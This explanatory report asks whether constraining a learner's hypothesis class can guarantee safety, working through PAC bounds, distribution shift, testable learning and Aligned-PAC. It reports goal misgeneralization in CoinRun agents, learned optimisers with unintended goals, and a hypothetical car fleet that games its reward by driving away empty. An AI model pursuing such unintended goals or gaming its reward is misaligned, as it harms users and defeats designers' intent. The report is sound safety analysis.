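# Can constraints on a learner's architecture guarantee that it avoids unsafe objectives?

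## What would it take for an architecture to rule out an unsafe objective?

In machine learning, a program called the learner works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. When the learner is a neural network, the kind of system behind current chatbots, its designers first choose an architecture, which is the fixed layout of a very large calculation. Training then sets the parameters, the adjustable numbers that the layout leaves open. Training can therefore produce only rules that the layout can express.

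AI safety researchers worry that training could produce a system that competently pursues a goal nobody intended and causes serious harm. The architecture determines which rules are possible, so designers might be able to choose one that makes such a system impossible. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what learners can achieve, has the concepts to make that idea precise, and a household thermostat can illustrate most of them.

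### The terms of learning theory

Suppose a thermostat learns a single number, *a*, and switches the heating on whenever the room is colder than *a*. The learner is the procedure that picks *a* from the householder's past adjustments. Its hypothesis class is the set of rules it can pick from, one for each possible value of *a*. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call such rules threshold functions: *h*(*x*) = 1 if *x* < *a*, and 0 otherwise. For the thermostat, *x* is the room temperature and 1 means "heating on".

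A loss is a number that scores mistakes, for example one point each time the heating stays off when the householder wants it on. The training distribution is the source of the examples, and it determines how often each kind appears. For a thermostat installed in November, the examples include many cold evenings and no heatwaves. The simplest textbook learner picks the rule with the lowest average loss on the examples it has received.

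A problem is realizable if the hypothesis class contains the correct rule, as it does when the householder always wants 21 degrees, because *a* can equal 21. If the householder wants 21 by day and 17 by night, the class is misspecified, meaning it doesn't contain the correct rule, because no single value of *a* gives both temperatures. More data does not reduce the loss that remains under the best available rule, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the approximation error.

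Some learners choose a sequence of actions. Their policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as turning left at a particular junction. A reward is a number that scores the results of those actions, such as ten points for reaching a coin. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use, as when the thermostat trained in November is used in July.

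Theorists also need to measure how rich a class is, and they usually use its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold rule can label any one temperature "on" or "off", depending on *a*. But no threshold gives "off" at 15 degrees and "on" at 20, so the class of threshold rules has VC dimension 1. Rules that switch on inside an interval have VC dimension 2, and rectangles in a plane with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. Counting parameters is not a reliable substitute, because the textbook also describes a family of rules, built from a sine wave, that has one adjustable parameter and infinite VC dimension.

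### A thermostat with two ranges

Suppose the designers restrict *a* to values between 16 and 24 degrees. The thermostat then cannot overheat the house, because whenever the room is at 24 degrees or more, *x* < *a* is false for every permitted *a* and the heating is off. This proof does not depend on the examples, the loss or the learner, so it holds even if the records are corrupt or the season changes.

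If *a* can instead range from 0 to 80, the learner will very probably still settle near 21 when given sensible examples. But the class then contains the rule "heat until the room reaches 60", and a jammed control panel that records the wrong requests could lead the learner to choose it.

Both classes have VC dimension 1, so the standard measure of richness does not separate the safe one from the dangerous one. Counting members doesn't help either, because safety depends on which rules a class contains. A class whose only rule is *a* = 60 has one member, and it always overheats the house. If the thermostat instead learns a separate setting for each hour of the day, in half-degree steps from 16 to 24, there are 17²⁴ possible schedules (about 3 × 10²⁹), and none of them heats a room above 24 degrees. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a limit to programs of at most a billion bits of C++ code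 as a reasonably mild restriction. That limit is enough for their purpose, which is to bound error, but the class still contains every harmful program that fits into 125 megabytes.

Even the safe thermostat will overheat the room if its sensor reads ten degrees low or its switch welds shut, although its rule is a permitted one. The claim that it cannot overheat the room therefore depends on a description of the sensor, the heater and the house as well as on the rule. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) includes this dependence in its definition of a guaranteed safe system, which needs a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The restriction also makes the thermostat less useful, because a householder who goes away for a month cannot have the house kept at 8 degrees, just enough to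 stop the pipes freezing.

### Hard constraints and soft biases

The limit of 24 degrees is a hard constraint because it removes rules from the class. Designers can instead give the learner a soft bias, which makes it prefer some rules over others without removing any.

Enough data can overcome a soft bias against the dangerous rule, but not a hard constraint. Suppose the learner minimises the sum of the squared distances between *a* and the temperatures in its records, plus a penalty of 100 × (*a* − 24)² whenever *a* exceeds 24. If the records consist of ten faulty requests for 60 degrees, the best value of *a* is about 27.3. With a thousand faulty requests, it is about 56.7. Under the hard constraint, it is 24 in both cases.

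Soft biases work well for accuracy. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that hard constraints on the hypothesis class are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because they may exclude a solution that turns out to be needed. In his running example, he fits a high-order polynomial to data with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, so the curve bends only as far as the data require. Across three test problems and a range of data sizes, a fifteenth-order polynomial with this penalty matched or beat both a second-order polynomial and a fifteenth-order one without the penalty.

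Large neural networks appear to work in much this way. In a debate about language learning, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) responds to the objection that every learner has a hard constraint because it has some fixed class of computable hypotheses. The paper accepts this but argues that in large networks, soft preferences within the class affect what the network learns more than the outer limits of the class do.

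Both arguments concern how well a learner usually generalises, but a guarantee has to cover every rule in the class, including those the learner is unlikely to choose. The design habits that have made neural networks accurate therefore conflict with the one property that made the thermostat easy to certify.

Hard constraints can also fail to do what their designers intended. A convolutional network, which is commonly used to process images, has shared parameters that should make its output shift with the image. Wilson cites a finding that trained vision transformers, which have no such constraint, can follow this symmetry more closely than convolutional networks, because sampling artefacts break it in convolutional networks. A proof about an architecture applies to the calculation that actually runs, which may differ slightly from the designers' description.

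### The training objective and the learned objective

"Objective" has two senses here. The training objective is the loss or reward that training uses to score candidate systems. A learned objective is a goal that the trained system itself represents and pursues, and this is the sense that concerns this report. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with a bottle cap, which its designer selected because it keeps water in, but which contains no goal and searches for nothing. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it, and they note that a trained system need not have such an objective.

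A thermostat compares two numbers and flips a switch, so it has no objective in the sense used here, even though people say it is "trying" to keep the room warm. It can still do harm if it is set to 60°C. An architecture could therefore rule out unsafe objectives and still allow unsafe behaviour.

When a system acts as if it had a goal, that goal may differ from the training objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still dodging the obstacles competently. Their behaviour was better described as moving right than as seeking the coin.

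It is harder to say whether "move right" was a goal inside the network. Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness by behaviour. They count a policy as an agent if the hypothesis that it optimises some reward predicts its behaviour better than the hypothesis that it is a device following a fixed rule. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that nobody can yet demonstrate conclusively that such cases involve a learned goal that differed from the intended one.

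In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a coding model as it worked through tasks of several steps. They found an encoding of the next step, before the model began to write it, in 122 of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. When they copied the encoding from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same step in the new language. This is good evidence that a network can represent a goal and act on it. But these goals were steps listed in the prompt, so the study leaves open whether training itself fixes any goal in the model.

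In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid to a target square. They added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. One could call this a small learned objective or a habit of association. Arghal and colleagues say there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

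### Three routes to a guarantee

Let *H* be the hypothesis class and *U* the set of unsafe systems. A guarantee holds if *H* contains no member of *U*, if training can never select one, or if the system's effects stay within safe limits whichever member of *H* training selects. These are the only options, because harm is possible if *H* contains an unsafe member that training can select and nothing limits its effects.

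The range of 16 to 24 degrees removes every unsafe member from the class, and this method has uses beyond thermostats. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained a small neural network on 19,064 records to predict from a law student's admission test score and undergraduate grades whether the student would pass the bar exam. The network sometimes gave people lower scores for better grades. For example, at a test score of 15, a grade average of 2.7 scored higher than 3.5. They then trained another type of model under a hard constraint, *f*(*x*, *z* + *δ*) ≥ *f*(*x*, *z*) for every positive *δ*, which means that raising a grade or test score *z*, with everything else (*x*) equal, never lowers the result. Accuracy on new data was 94.97%, against 94.89% for the network. The guarantee did not measurably reduce accuracy here, though Wang and Gupta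 warn that such a constraint can lower test accuracy where the data are biased.

A designer could also try to exclude learned objectives altogether. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for every input, can never be an optimiser. But it can still store harmful answers, and no table is large enough to cover the inputs a general assistant receives.

Blocking the selection leaves the dangerous rules in the class and relies on training never to return them. For example, the thermostat could keep its full range of 0 to 80 while the learner sets *a* to the average of the householder's requests, typed into a panel that accepts only 16 to 24. Then *a* always lies between 16 and 24. This guarantee is as strict as the earlier one but much more fragile, because replacing the panel or the averaging rule removes it.

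The arguments for neural networks are weaker than the one for the thermostat. Hubinger and colleagues observe that training improves a network by small steps, and so may miss a program whose near neighbours all perform badly. This makes some programs hard to reach, but does not prove that training never reaches them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a more formal argument for a system that only estimates probabilities. It calls a training objective *J* consequence-invariant if *J*(*Q*) = *J*(*σQ*) for every predictor *Q* and every *σ* in a set of mathematical shufflings of consequences. Training then has no direct signal from the effects of deployment that would favour dangerous predictors. This property motivates the assumption behind the safety bound but does not guarantee it, because a search that does not favour dangerous predictors might still find one.

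Limiting the effects means adding something outside the learner, such as a switch that cuts the power at 26 degrees whatever the value of *a*. Logically, this is the first route applied to the learner and the switch together, so the combined system must have no unsafe member. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a counterpart for AI agents. When an agent proposes to install a software patch, a separate predictor forecasts the consequences. A deployment layer compares the forecast with preset thresholds, then allows the patch, asks for human approval or falls back on something safer. Unlike the switch, which measures the temperature itself, the deployment layer relies on a forecast, so its protection is only as good as the predictor. A designer can also narrow the channel through which a system acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) does this by confining its proposed "Scientist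 AI" to probabilistic answers, though it concedes that the system might acquire agent-like properties anyway.

The logic is simple, but its conditions are hard to establish for a hypothesis class rich enough to be useful. Engineers can build a model in which a higher grade never lowers the score, because that requirement is an inequality between outputs. They have no such formula for "pursues no unsafe objective", because researchers cannot yet say reliably which objectives a given network has. The CoinRun experiments suggest a further obstacle. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents with the same architecture went for the coin far more often. The same hypothesis class evidently contained both the intended policy and an unintended one, and the two shared nearly all of the skill that made either useful.

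*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or add assumptions that differ greatly from how developers train leading models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly judged that formal verification and related techniques may eventually support sound quantitative assurances, but that the methods of mid-2025 could not give strong ones about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

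## What does a learnability guarantee promise about a constrained learner?

Learning theory's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee is that a learner given enough random examples has a probability of at least 1 − δ of choosing a rule that is wrong on less than a fraction ε of new inputs. The designer chooses δ and ε. The guarantee gets easier to obtain as the hypothesis class gets smaller.

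### The bound for a finite class

Suppose a robot learns to lead people out of buildings in an emergency, and its hypothesis class *H* contains 1,000 rules for choosing a direction. The problem is realizable, meaning that one of the rules is always right. The robot receives *m* examples, each a random situation with its correct direction, and picks any rule that gets all of them right.

The learner fails only if it picks a bad rule, meaning one with an error of ε or more on new inputs. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets all *m* right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than exp(−ε*m*). *H* contains at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives every example is at most |*H*| × exp(−ε*m*). Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for *m* gives

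*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington introduce this as the most basic bound on how much data a learner needs. For 1,000 rules and ε = δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are 6.91 and 4.61, and *m* is 1,152. After that many examples, there is at least a 99% chance that the robot's rule errs on fewer than 1 in 100 new inputs.

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so halving the class lowers the bound by just 69 examples. For a class of two rules, the bound is 530 examples. For the class of all programs of at most a billion bits, ln|*H*| is about 693 million and the bound is roughly 69 billion examples, whether or not some of those programs are dangerous.

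### Infinite and misspecified classes

The thermostat's class has one rule for every real number *a*, so ln|*H*| is infinite and the formula is useless. But infinitely many rules can still give only a limited number of different answers on a finite set of inputs. If someone sorts 2*m* temperatures from cold to warm, a threshold can split them in only 2*m* + 1 places. Theorists write *H*[2*m*] for the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on 2*m* inputs. A second set of notes from the University of Washington bounds the error of any rule that fits all *m* examples by

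(2/*m*) × log₂(2*H*[2*m*]/δ).

For threshold rules with ε = δ = 0.01, about 4,130 examples are enough, although the class is infinite.

VC dimension controls how fast *H*[2*m*] grows. If a class has VC dimension *d*, the number of labellings grows no faster than the number of inputs raised to the power *d*. Its logarithm is then roughly *d* × ln *m*, so *d* takes the place of ln|*H*|. A class with infinite VC dimension can produce all 2²ᵐ labellings. The bound on the error then exceeds 4, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1.

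Both formulas assume that the correct rule is in the class. A designer who removes rules to make a system safer may remove the correct one by accident. The agnostic version of PAC learning then applies, which makes no assumption about where the correct answers come from. The learner has to compare rules that all make some mistakes, and this takes more data. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give *m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²), or 57,565 examples for the robot's 1,000 rules, fifty times as many as before. With only 1,152 examples, the corresponding formula in notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) allows a rule's true error to exceed its error on the examples by up to 7.3 percentage points.

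The agnostic guarantee is also of a weaker kind, because it ensures only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best rule in the class, however bad that rule is. If the best single setting for a thermostat is wrong 20% of the time, the learned setting will be wrong about 20% of the time too. "Best" means lowest average loss, so a rule that makes few mistakes, all disastrous, can beat one that makes many harmless ones.

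### The exit sign and the east wall

Suppose the robot's 1,000 rules include "follow the exit sign", which is correct, and "head for the east wall". In the training buildings the exit is almost always in the east wall, so the two rules disagree on only 1 input in 10,000. The east-wall rule therefore has an error of 0.0001, one hundredth of the maximum the designer allowed.

With 1,152 examples, the chance that none of them separates the two rules is 0.9999¹¹⁵², or about 89%. In that case, both rules fit every example, and the learner may return either. The PAC bound holds whichever rule it returns, because the bound concerns new inputs from the same source as the training examples. If the robot then moves to a building where the exit is in another wall half the time, the east-wall rule fails half the time. The agents in the CoinRun experiments, which ran to the right instead of to the coin,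 had also learned from data that did not separate the two goals.

Making the class smaller does not help by itself. If only these two rules are left, the bound falls to 530 examples, and the chance that no example separates the two rises to 95%. More data helps, since 46,050 examples give a 99% chance that at least one separates them. But if the exit is in the east wall in every training building, no number of examples will separate the rules.

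A hard constraint could solve the problem by excluding the east-wall rule. An architecture without a compass or any other source of direction cannot represent "east", so the learner could not choose that rule. To build such an architecture, the designers would have to suspect in advance that this was the rule to worry about, and the PAC bound does not help them identify it.

### When the situations change

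In domain adaptation, a learner has labelled examples from training and unlabelled inputs from the new setting, like a robot that can look around a new building before an emergency. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make adaptation possible. The first is covariate shift, in which the correct answer to any given input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. The second is that the old and new inputs are hard to tell apart using the rules in the class. The third is that a single rule in the class has low error in both settings.

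Learning succeeds when the training inputs and new inputs are similar and one rule works well on both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift does not remove the need for either condition. If either is missing, then for every learner and every number of examples, the correct answers can be assigned so that, with probability at least one half, the learner is wrong on at least half of the new inputs.

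The proof works even for the thermostat's class of thresholds, which has VC dimension 1. It uses a row of closely spaced points between 0 and 1. The odd-numbered points are the training inputs, all labeled 0, and the even-numbered points are the new inputs. The two sets interleave so finely that no threshold, nor any interval between two thresholds, can separate them. The even-numbered points could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and the learner receives the same training data in both cases. Whatever rule it outputs, its error rates on the new inputs in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time.

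Real labels rarely alternate between neighbouring points, but the companion theorem covers cases where a good rule exists and the inputs have changed. The robot's new building is an ordinary example. The exit-sign rule is in the class and works everywhere, but the robot still may not have learned it.

Training on every kind of input is not enough either. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), this holds even when some rule in the class is perfect in the new setting, the class cannot distinguish training inputs from new ones, and every region of new inputs is at least half as likely in training as in use. The survey concludes that VC dimension alone cannot bound the data required.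 However, Ben-David and Urner also found cases where most of the sample can be unlabelled inputs from the new setting, which are often much cheaper to collect.

Giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs can reduce or increase a learner's error in a new setting. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks with identical training data. Weighting cut the error in the new setting from 100% to almost zero on one task and raised it from zero to almost 100% on the other. The learner cannot tell from its training data which task it faces.

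### What a smaller class buys

In lecture notes, Tian (2024) splits the error in the new setting into the lowest error that any rule in the class can reach there, a sampling term proportional to √(VC dimension / number of examples), and terms that measure how far the correct answers and the inputs have changed. In this breakdown, a smaller class reduces only the sampling term, and it may raise the lowest error that the class can reach.

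A finer version gives the class more influence. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a standard result that the error of a rule *h* in use is at most the sum of

- its error in training,
- the joint error λ, which is the smallest total of training error and error in use that any single rule in the class achieves, and
- the discrepancy, which is the largest increase, from training to use, in how often *h* disagrees with some rule in the class.

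For a robot that has learned the east-wall rule from a class of two, these are 0.0001, 0 and 0.4999. The bound is 0.5, which is exactly the robot's failure rate.

The robot can estimate the discrepancy without labels by counting how often the two rules point in different directions as it looks around the new building. But nobody can generally estimate λ without knowing correct answers there, which limits what a constraint can achieve. If the designers keep only the exit-sign rule, all three terms become 0. If they keep only the east-wall rule, the discrepancy is also 0, and the training error is 0.0001, which a sample of 1,152 will most likely show as 0. Both constraints then look perfect on every measurement the designers have, but λ is 0 in the first case and 0.5001 in the second. The designers therefore need information from outside the data to know which rule to remove.

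Stavropoulos tightens the bound by giving the learner a different goal, multiaccuracy, which requires that *h* disagree with each rule in the class at most slightly more often than the training labels do. A learner that achieves this has an error in use of at most λ plus the discrepancy plus a small ε, with no separate term for its training error. The joint error λ remains, and earlier work had shown that it is unavoidable in the worst case.

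### Learners that test for a shift

A learner could refuse to give an answer if the inputs have changed too much. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) formalises this idea. The learner sees labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the new setting, then either rejects the new setting or accepts it and outputs a rule. When the correct rule is in the class, the learner must meet two conditions, each with high probability. If it accepts, its rule has an error of at most ε on the new inputs. If the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts. Without the second condition, a learner could meet the first by always rejecting.

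This model makes no assumption about the new setting. In the exit-sign case, a learner that kept both surviving rules could detect that they disagreed on half the inputs in the new building and reject the building.

Real classes contain far too many rules to compare in pairs, and all known methods for computing the discrepancy exactly take exponential time even for simple classes. Klivans and colleagues found methods that avoid this computation. One compares the moments of the old and new inputs, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates, and rejects if they differ. If they match, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels. This works when simple polynomials can bound every rule in the class closely from above and below, because the moments determine those polynomials' average values on the new inputs. A second method applies to halfspaces, which are rules that divide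 the inputs with a flat boundary. It estimates the boundary very accurately and checks that few new inputs fall in the narrow zone where the boundary's position is still uncertain.

Such methods give efficient learners for halfspaces through the origin, and slower ones for general halfspaces, decision trees and some other simple classes. Constraining the class reduces the number of examples needed, and the simple structure of the rules also lets the learner certify its own accuracy in a new setting. The certificate covers only average error, so a learner that stays within the allowed error ε may still be wrong on the input that matters most.

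Testable learning can also take much longer than ordinary PAC learning. For some classes, ordinary PAC learners can succeed in time that grows roughly as 2 to the power √*d*, where *d* is the number of input coordinates. Klivans and colleagues proved that a testable learner for these classes needs time that grows as 2 to the power of a multiple of *d*. At *d* = 100, ignoring constants and smaller factors, that means about 10³⁰ steps instead of about a thousand.

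Their positive results also assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that efficient learning requires some such assumption. Without one, rejecting a whole setting is computationally as hard as abstaining input by input, and is believed to be intractable even for halfspaces. They also showed that a learner can learn halfspaces efficiently under any training distribution if, before it meets the new setting, it can ask for the correct answers to inputs it chooses.

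In practice, a learner may also reject a new setting because of a trivial change. For trees of halfspaces, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives learners that tolerate a difference of up to θ between the training and test distributions. In one version, this raises the error bound by 4√θ, so tolerating a difference of even 0.01 adds 0.4.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends some of this to neural networks, giving the first efficient testable learners for them. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and well-behaved, bounded training inputs, the running time is polynomial. For a broader family of networks, whose units may respond to their inputs in different ways, the running time contains a factor of 2 raised to about *k*√*k* × 2ᵗ⁻¹/ε, where *k* is the number of units in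 the first layer and *t* is the depth. A network with 100 such units, a depth of 2 and ε = 0.1 gives an exponent of about 20,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. Current language models have thousands of units in each of many layers, so computing these certificates for them is far from feasible.

### Alignment as generalisation across requirements

All of these results measure mistakes against a given loss. They leave open whether a low loss is what the designers actually want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, take up that question with a framework they call Aligned-PAC. (They had also published a theorem about learners that only fit data in 2020.)

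One way to formalize an intention is as a probability distribution over requirements. Each requirement has its own loss, source of examples and threshold, which is the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in hazardous situations. The aim is to find a model that is unlikely to violate a requirement drawn at random from the distribution.

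The thresholds prevent small gains elsewhere from offsetting a serious failure. If hazards make up 1 in 100,000 situations, a car that hits half of them adds only 0.000005 to its average collision rate. In a single combined loss, slightly smoother driving on wide roads could outweigh those collisions. Under Aligned-PAC, the car fails the hazard requirement however smoothly it drives.

Designers can also give a rare situation as much weight as they like. Suppose 5% of the robot's requirements concern buildings where the exit is not in the east wall. A random set of 100 requirements would then have only a 0.6% chance of including no such building.

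To measure whether success in training carries over, let *r* be a model's true average loss on a requirement and τ the threshold. The violation is *r* − τ if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The model's risk is the average of the squared violation over a set of requirements, and the misalignment gap is

*G* = (risk over the whole distribution of requirements) − (risk over the training requirements).

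A large positive gap means that the model does much worse on new data than it did in training. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is also small, because a model that does equally badly on training data and new data has a gap of 0.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that evaluators can estimate this gap by testing a finished model. When all losses and thresholds are between 0 and 1, the evaluators draw *N* = 8 × ln(4/δ)/ε² requirements, rounded up, from the whole distribution and another *N* from the training set. They then test the model on 1/ε fresh examples of each requirement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true gap. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, *N* is 3,506 and each requirement needs 10 examples, so the two samples need 70,120 examples in total.

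These numbers come from two sources of error. Averaging over 3,506 random requirements leaves an uncertainty of 0.025. Judging each requirement on only 10 examples makes violations look larger than they are, by at most another 0.025. Each of the two risks is therefore accurate to within 0.05, and their difference to within 0.1. A more elaborate procedure tests most requirements on very few examples and a few on many, which reduces the total number of examples from the order of 1/ε³ to 1/ε². They also prove that, in general, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

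An accuracy of 0.1 can allow violations larger than 0.1, because the risk squares each violation. A risk of 0.1 could mean that the model exceeds the threshold by 0.5 on 40% of all requirements.

This result needs no bound on the hypothesis class. The PAC bound for a finite class multiplies by |*H*| because the learner chooses its rule after seeing the examples, and a larger class makes it more likely that some bad rule fits them by luck. Here the evaluators fix the model before they draw the test requirements, so they only need to guard against that one model passing by luck. They need 3,506 fresh requirements whether the model is a thermostat or a network with a trillion parameters, so constraining the architecture does not improve this kind of assurance. But if the developers use the results to change the model, the new version must be tested on fresh requirements.

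A related procedure certifies a model only if it passes every test. Suppose evaluators test a model on 600 random requirements, with 35 examples each. If the model's loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1% of all requirements, it has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. A sound model may still fail by chance if its loss is close to a threshold. Lowering the 1% to one in a million would require testing about 6 million requirements.

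None of these figures covers requirements outside the distribution. If nobody thought of buildings with exits in other walls, the east-wall robot can pass every test with a gap of zero. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution. They suggest that an AI agent could help propose missing requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model it tests.

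They also describe a way to train a model that meets all its training requirements at once. The method starts with equal weights on the requirements and trains a model to minimise the weighted average loss. It then tests that model on fresh examples, raises the weights of the requirements with the worst results and trains another model. After many rounds, it returns all the models and picks one at random for each use.

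The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that a single model in the hypothesis class satisfies practically every requirement by a margin γ. This assumption fails if the designer restricts the class too far. The second is that each round of training comes within some ξ, smaller than γ, of the best possible weighted loss, whatever the weights are. Nobody has shown that the usual training methods for neural networks achieve this.

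Under these assumptions, training with *n* requirements takes 32 × ln((*n* + 1)/δ)/(γ − ξ)² rounds. With 100 requirements, δ = 0.05 and γ − ξ = 0.1, that is 24,355 rounds, each of which trains a model. The guarantee covers only the average over the collection, so the collection can satisfy the hazard requirement even if 1 model in 100 fails it completely. The car will then use that model on about 1 trip in 100.

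The method guarantees success only on the training requirements. The main question Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open is how many of those a learner needs before its success extends to requirements it has never met. The answer again depends on the size of the hypothesis class. For a finite class, the counting argument behind the PAC bound gives a number if the learner knows its exact average loss on each requirement. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a class of 1,000 rules needs about 530 requirements. The class of programs of up to a billion bits needs about 35 billion, which is more than anyone could write.

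## Is a learner that only fits data free of unsafe objectives?

Six years before Aligned-PAC, two of its inventors co-wrote *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020), which made the much bolder claim that most machine learning then in use was already safe from the alignment problem because it only fits data. Such a learner works from a fixed set of examples and takes no actions in the world while it learns. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, tries out actions and adjusts its policy to raise a reward. It raises the reward by changing what happens, possibly in ways its designers did not foresee.

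In one thought experiment, a fleet of self-driving cars is rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping to the legal speed. All the cars stop, the passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive away empty at exactly the speed limit. This policy earns a very high reward because the reward does not depend on whether people can use the cars.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call such harm strategic, because the learner changes the world as it optimises. They call harm agnostic if it arises only later, as a side effect of a policy that the learner found without changing the world. Their example is binge viewing, which became a habit after Netflix's recommender learned viewers' tastes from data.

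### The definitions and the proof

An alignment verifier is a function that takes a sequence of world states and returns 1 if the sequence is aligned with human interests and 0 if it is catastrophic. A distribution over sequences is δ-aligned if a sequence drawn from it scores 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.001, the chance of drawing a catastrophic sequence is at most one in a thousand.

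A buffered environment is a stand-in for the real world, such as a driving simulator, with the same observations and actions but its own set of states. A learner is δ-non-strategic if it learns in a buffered environment and its finished policy produces a δ-aligned distribution there. The definition does not cover what the policy does in the real world.

Theorem 1 states that learning from data is non-strategic. Suppose a hospital trains a predictor on the records of pneumonia patients. In each record, *x* is what the doctors knew on admission and *y* is what happened to the patient. The proof treats the records as a buffered environment whose states are the pairs (*x*, *y*). At each step, the environment draws a record at random and gives *x* to the predictor *h*, whose action is its prediction *h*(*x*). The reward is minus the loss, so maximising the reward means fitting the data.

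The predictor *h* does not influence which record comes next, so the distribution of states is the same for every *h*. The verifier takes states as input, not actions (here, the predictions), so its verdict cannot depend on *h*. If the records are δ-aligned, they stay δ-aligned whichever predictor the learner chooses.

### A test that every predictor passes

The proof is valid, but it holds for every hypothesis in the class, so the theorem does not distinguish an excellent predictor from one that rates every dying patient as healthy. By this measure, a designer would gain nothing by removing every dangerous program from the class.

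The verdict depends only on the records, so it can also go against a learner whose predictor would save lives. If the verifier counts a death as catastrophic and 5% of the recorded patients died, no learner that uses those records is 0.001-non-strategic.

The result depends on leaving out the actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a verifier can work from states alone without loss of generality. That is reasonable in a driving simulator, where actions affect later states. For example, a car that turns left ends up further to the left. In the hospital records, predictions don't affect later states. If the state also included the latest prediction, the verifier could reject cases where the patient was dying and the predictor output "healthy". Different predictors would then produce different distributions, and the proof would fail.

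Like the thermostat, a predictor can be dangerous without having any objective. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The prediction fit the records, but only because doctors had treated these patients more aggressively. A hospital that gave them less care because of the prediction would endanger them.

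Theorem 1 shows an advantage of fitting a fixed dataset. The predictions cannot affect the examples used to score them, so training never rewards a predictor for changing the world. This removes one source of unsafe objectives, but it does not determine what the trained system pursues. Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility that a program that fits the data well might still contain a goal of its own, and Theorem 1 does not rule this out.

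### Side effect, misuse or neither

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a system trained only on data may lead to a catastrophe after its release. They class such harm as either a "butterfly effect" or malicious use, and regard neither as specific to AI. They argue that a definition that counted every later harm would rule out all technology. For example, combustion engines contribute to climate change, and self-driving cars that work exactly as intended could cause unrest by putting drivers out of work.

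This is a fair objection to an unlimited definition of misalignment, but the two categories miss some cases. The doctors in the asthma case mean well, so it isn't misuse. The harm follows directly from using a prediction for its obvious purpose, so it isn't a remote consequence of a complex system either.

Researchers on recommender systems would also object. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that whoever chooses a recommender also implicitly chooses how it will change its users. Krueger and colleagues see a specification problem when a recommender gains accuracy by making its users more predictable. Its designers wanted it to predict users as they already were, but measured only accuracy.

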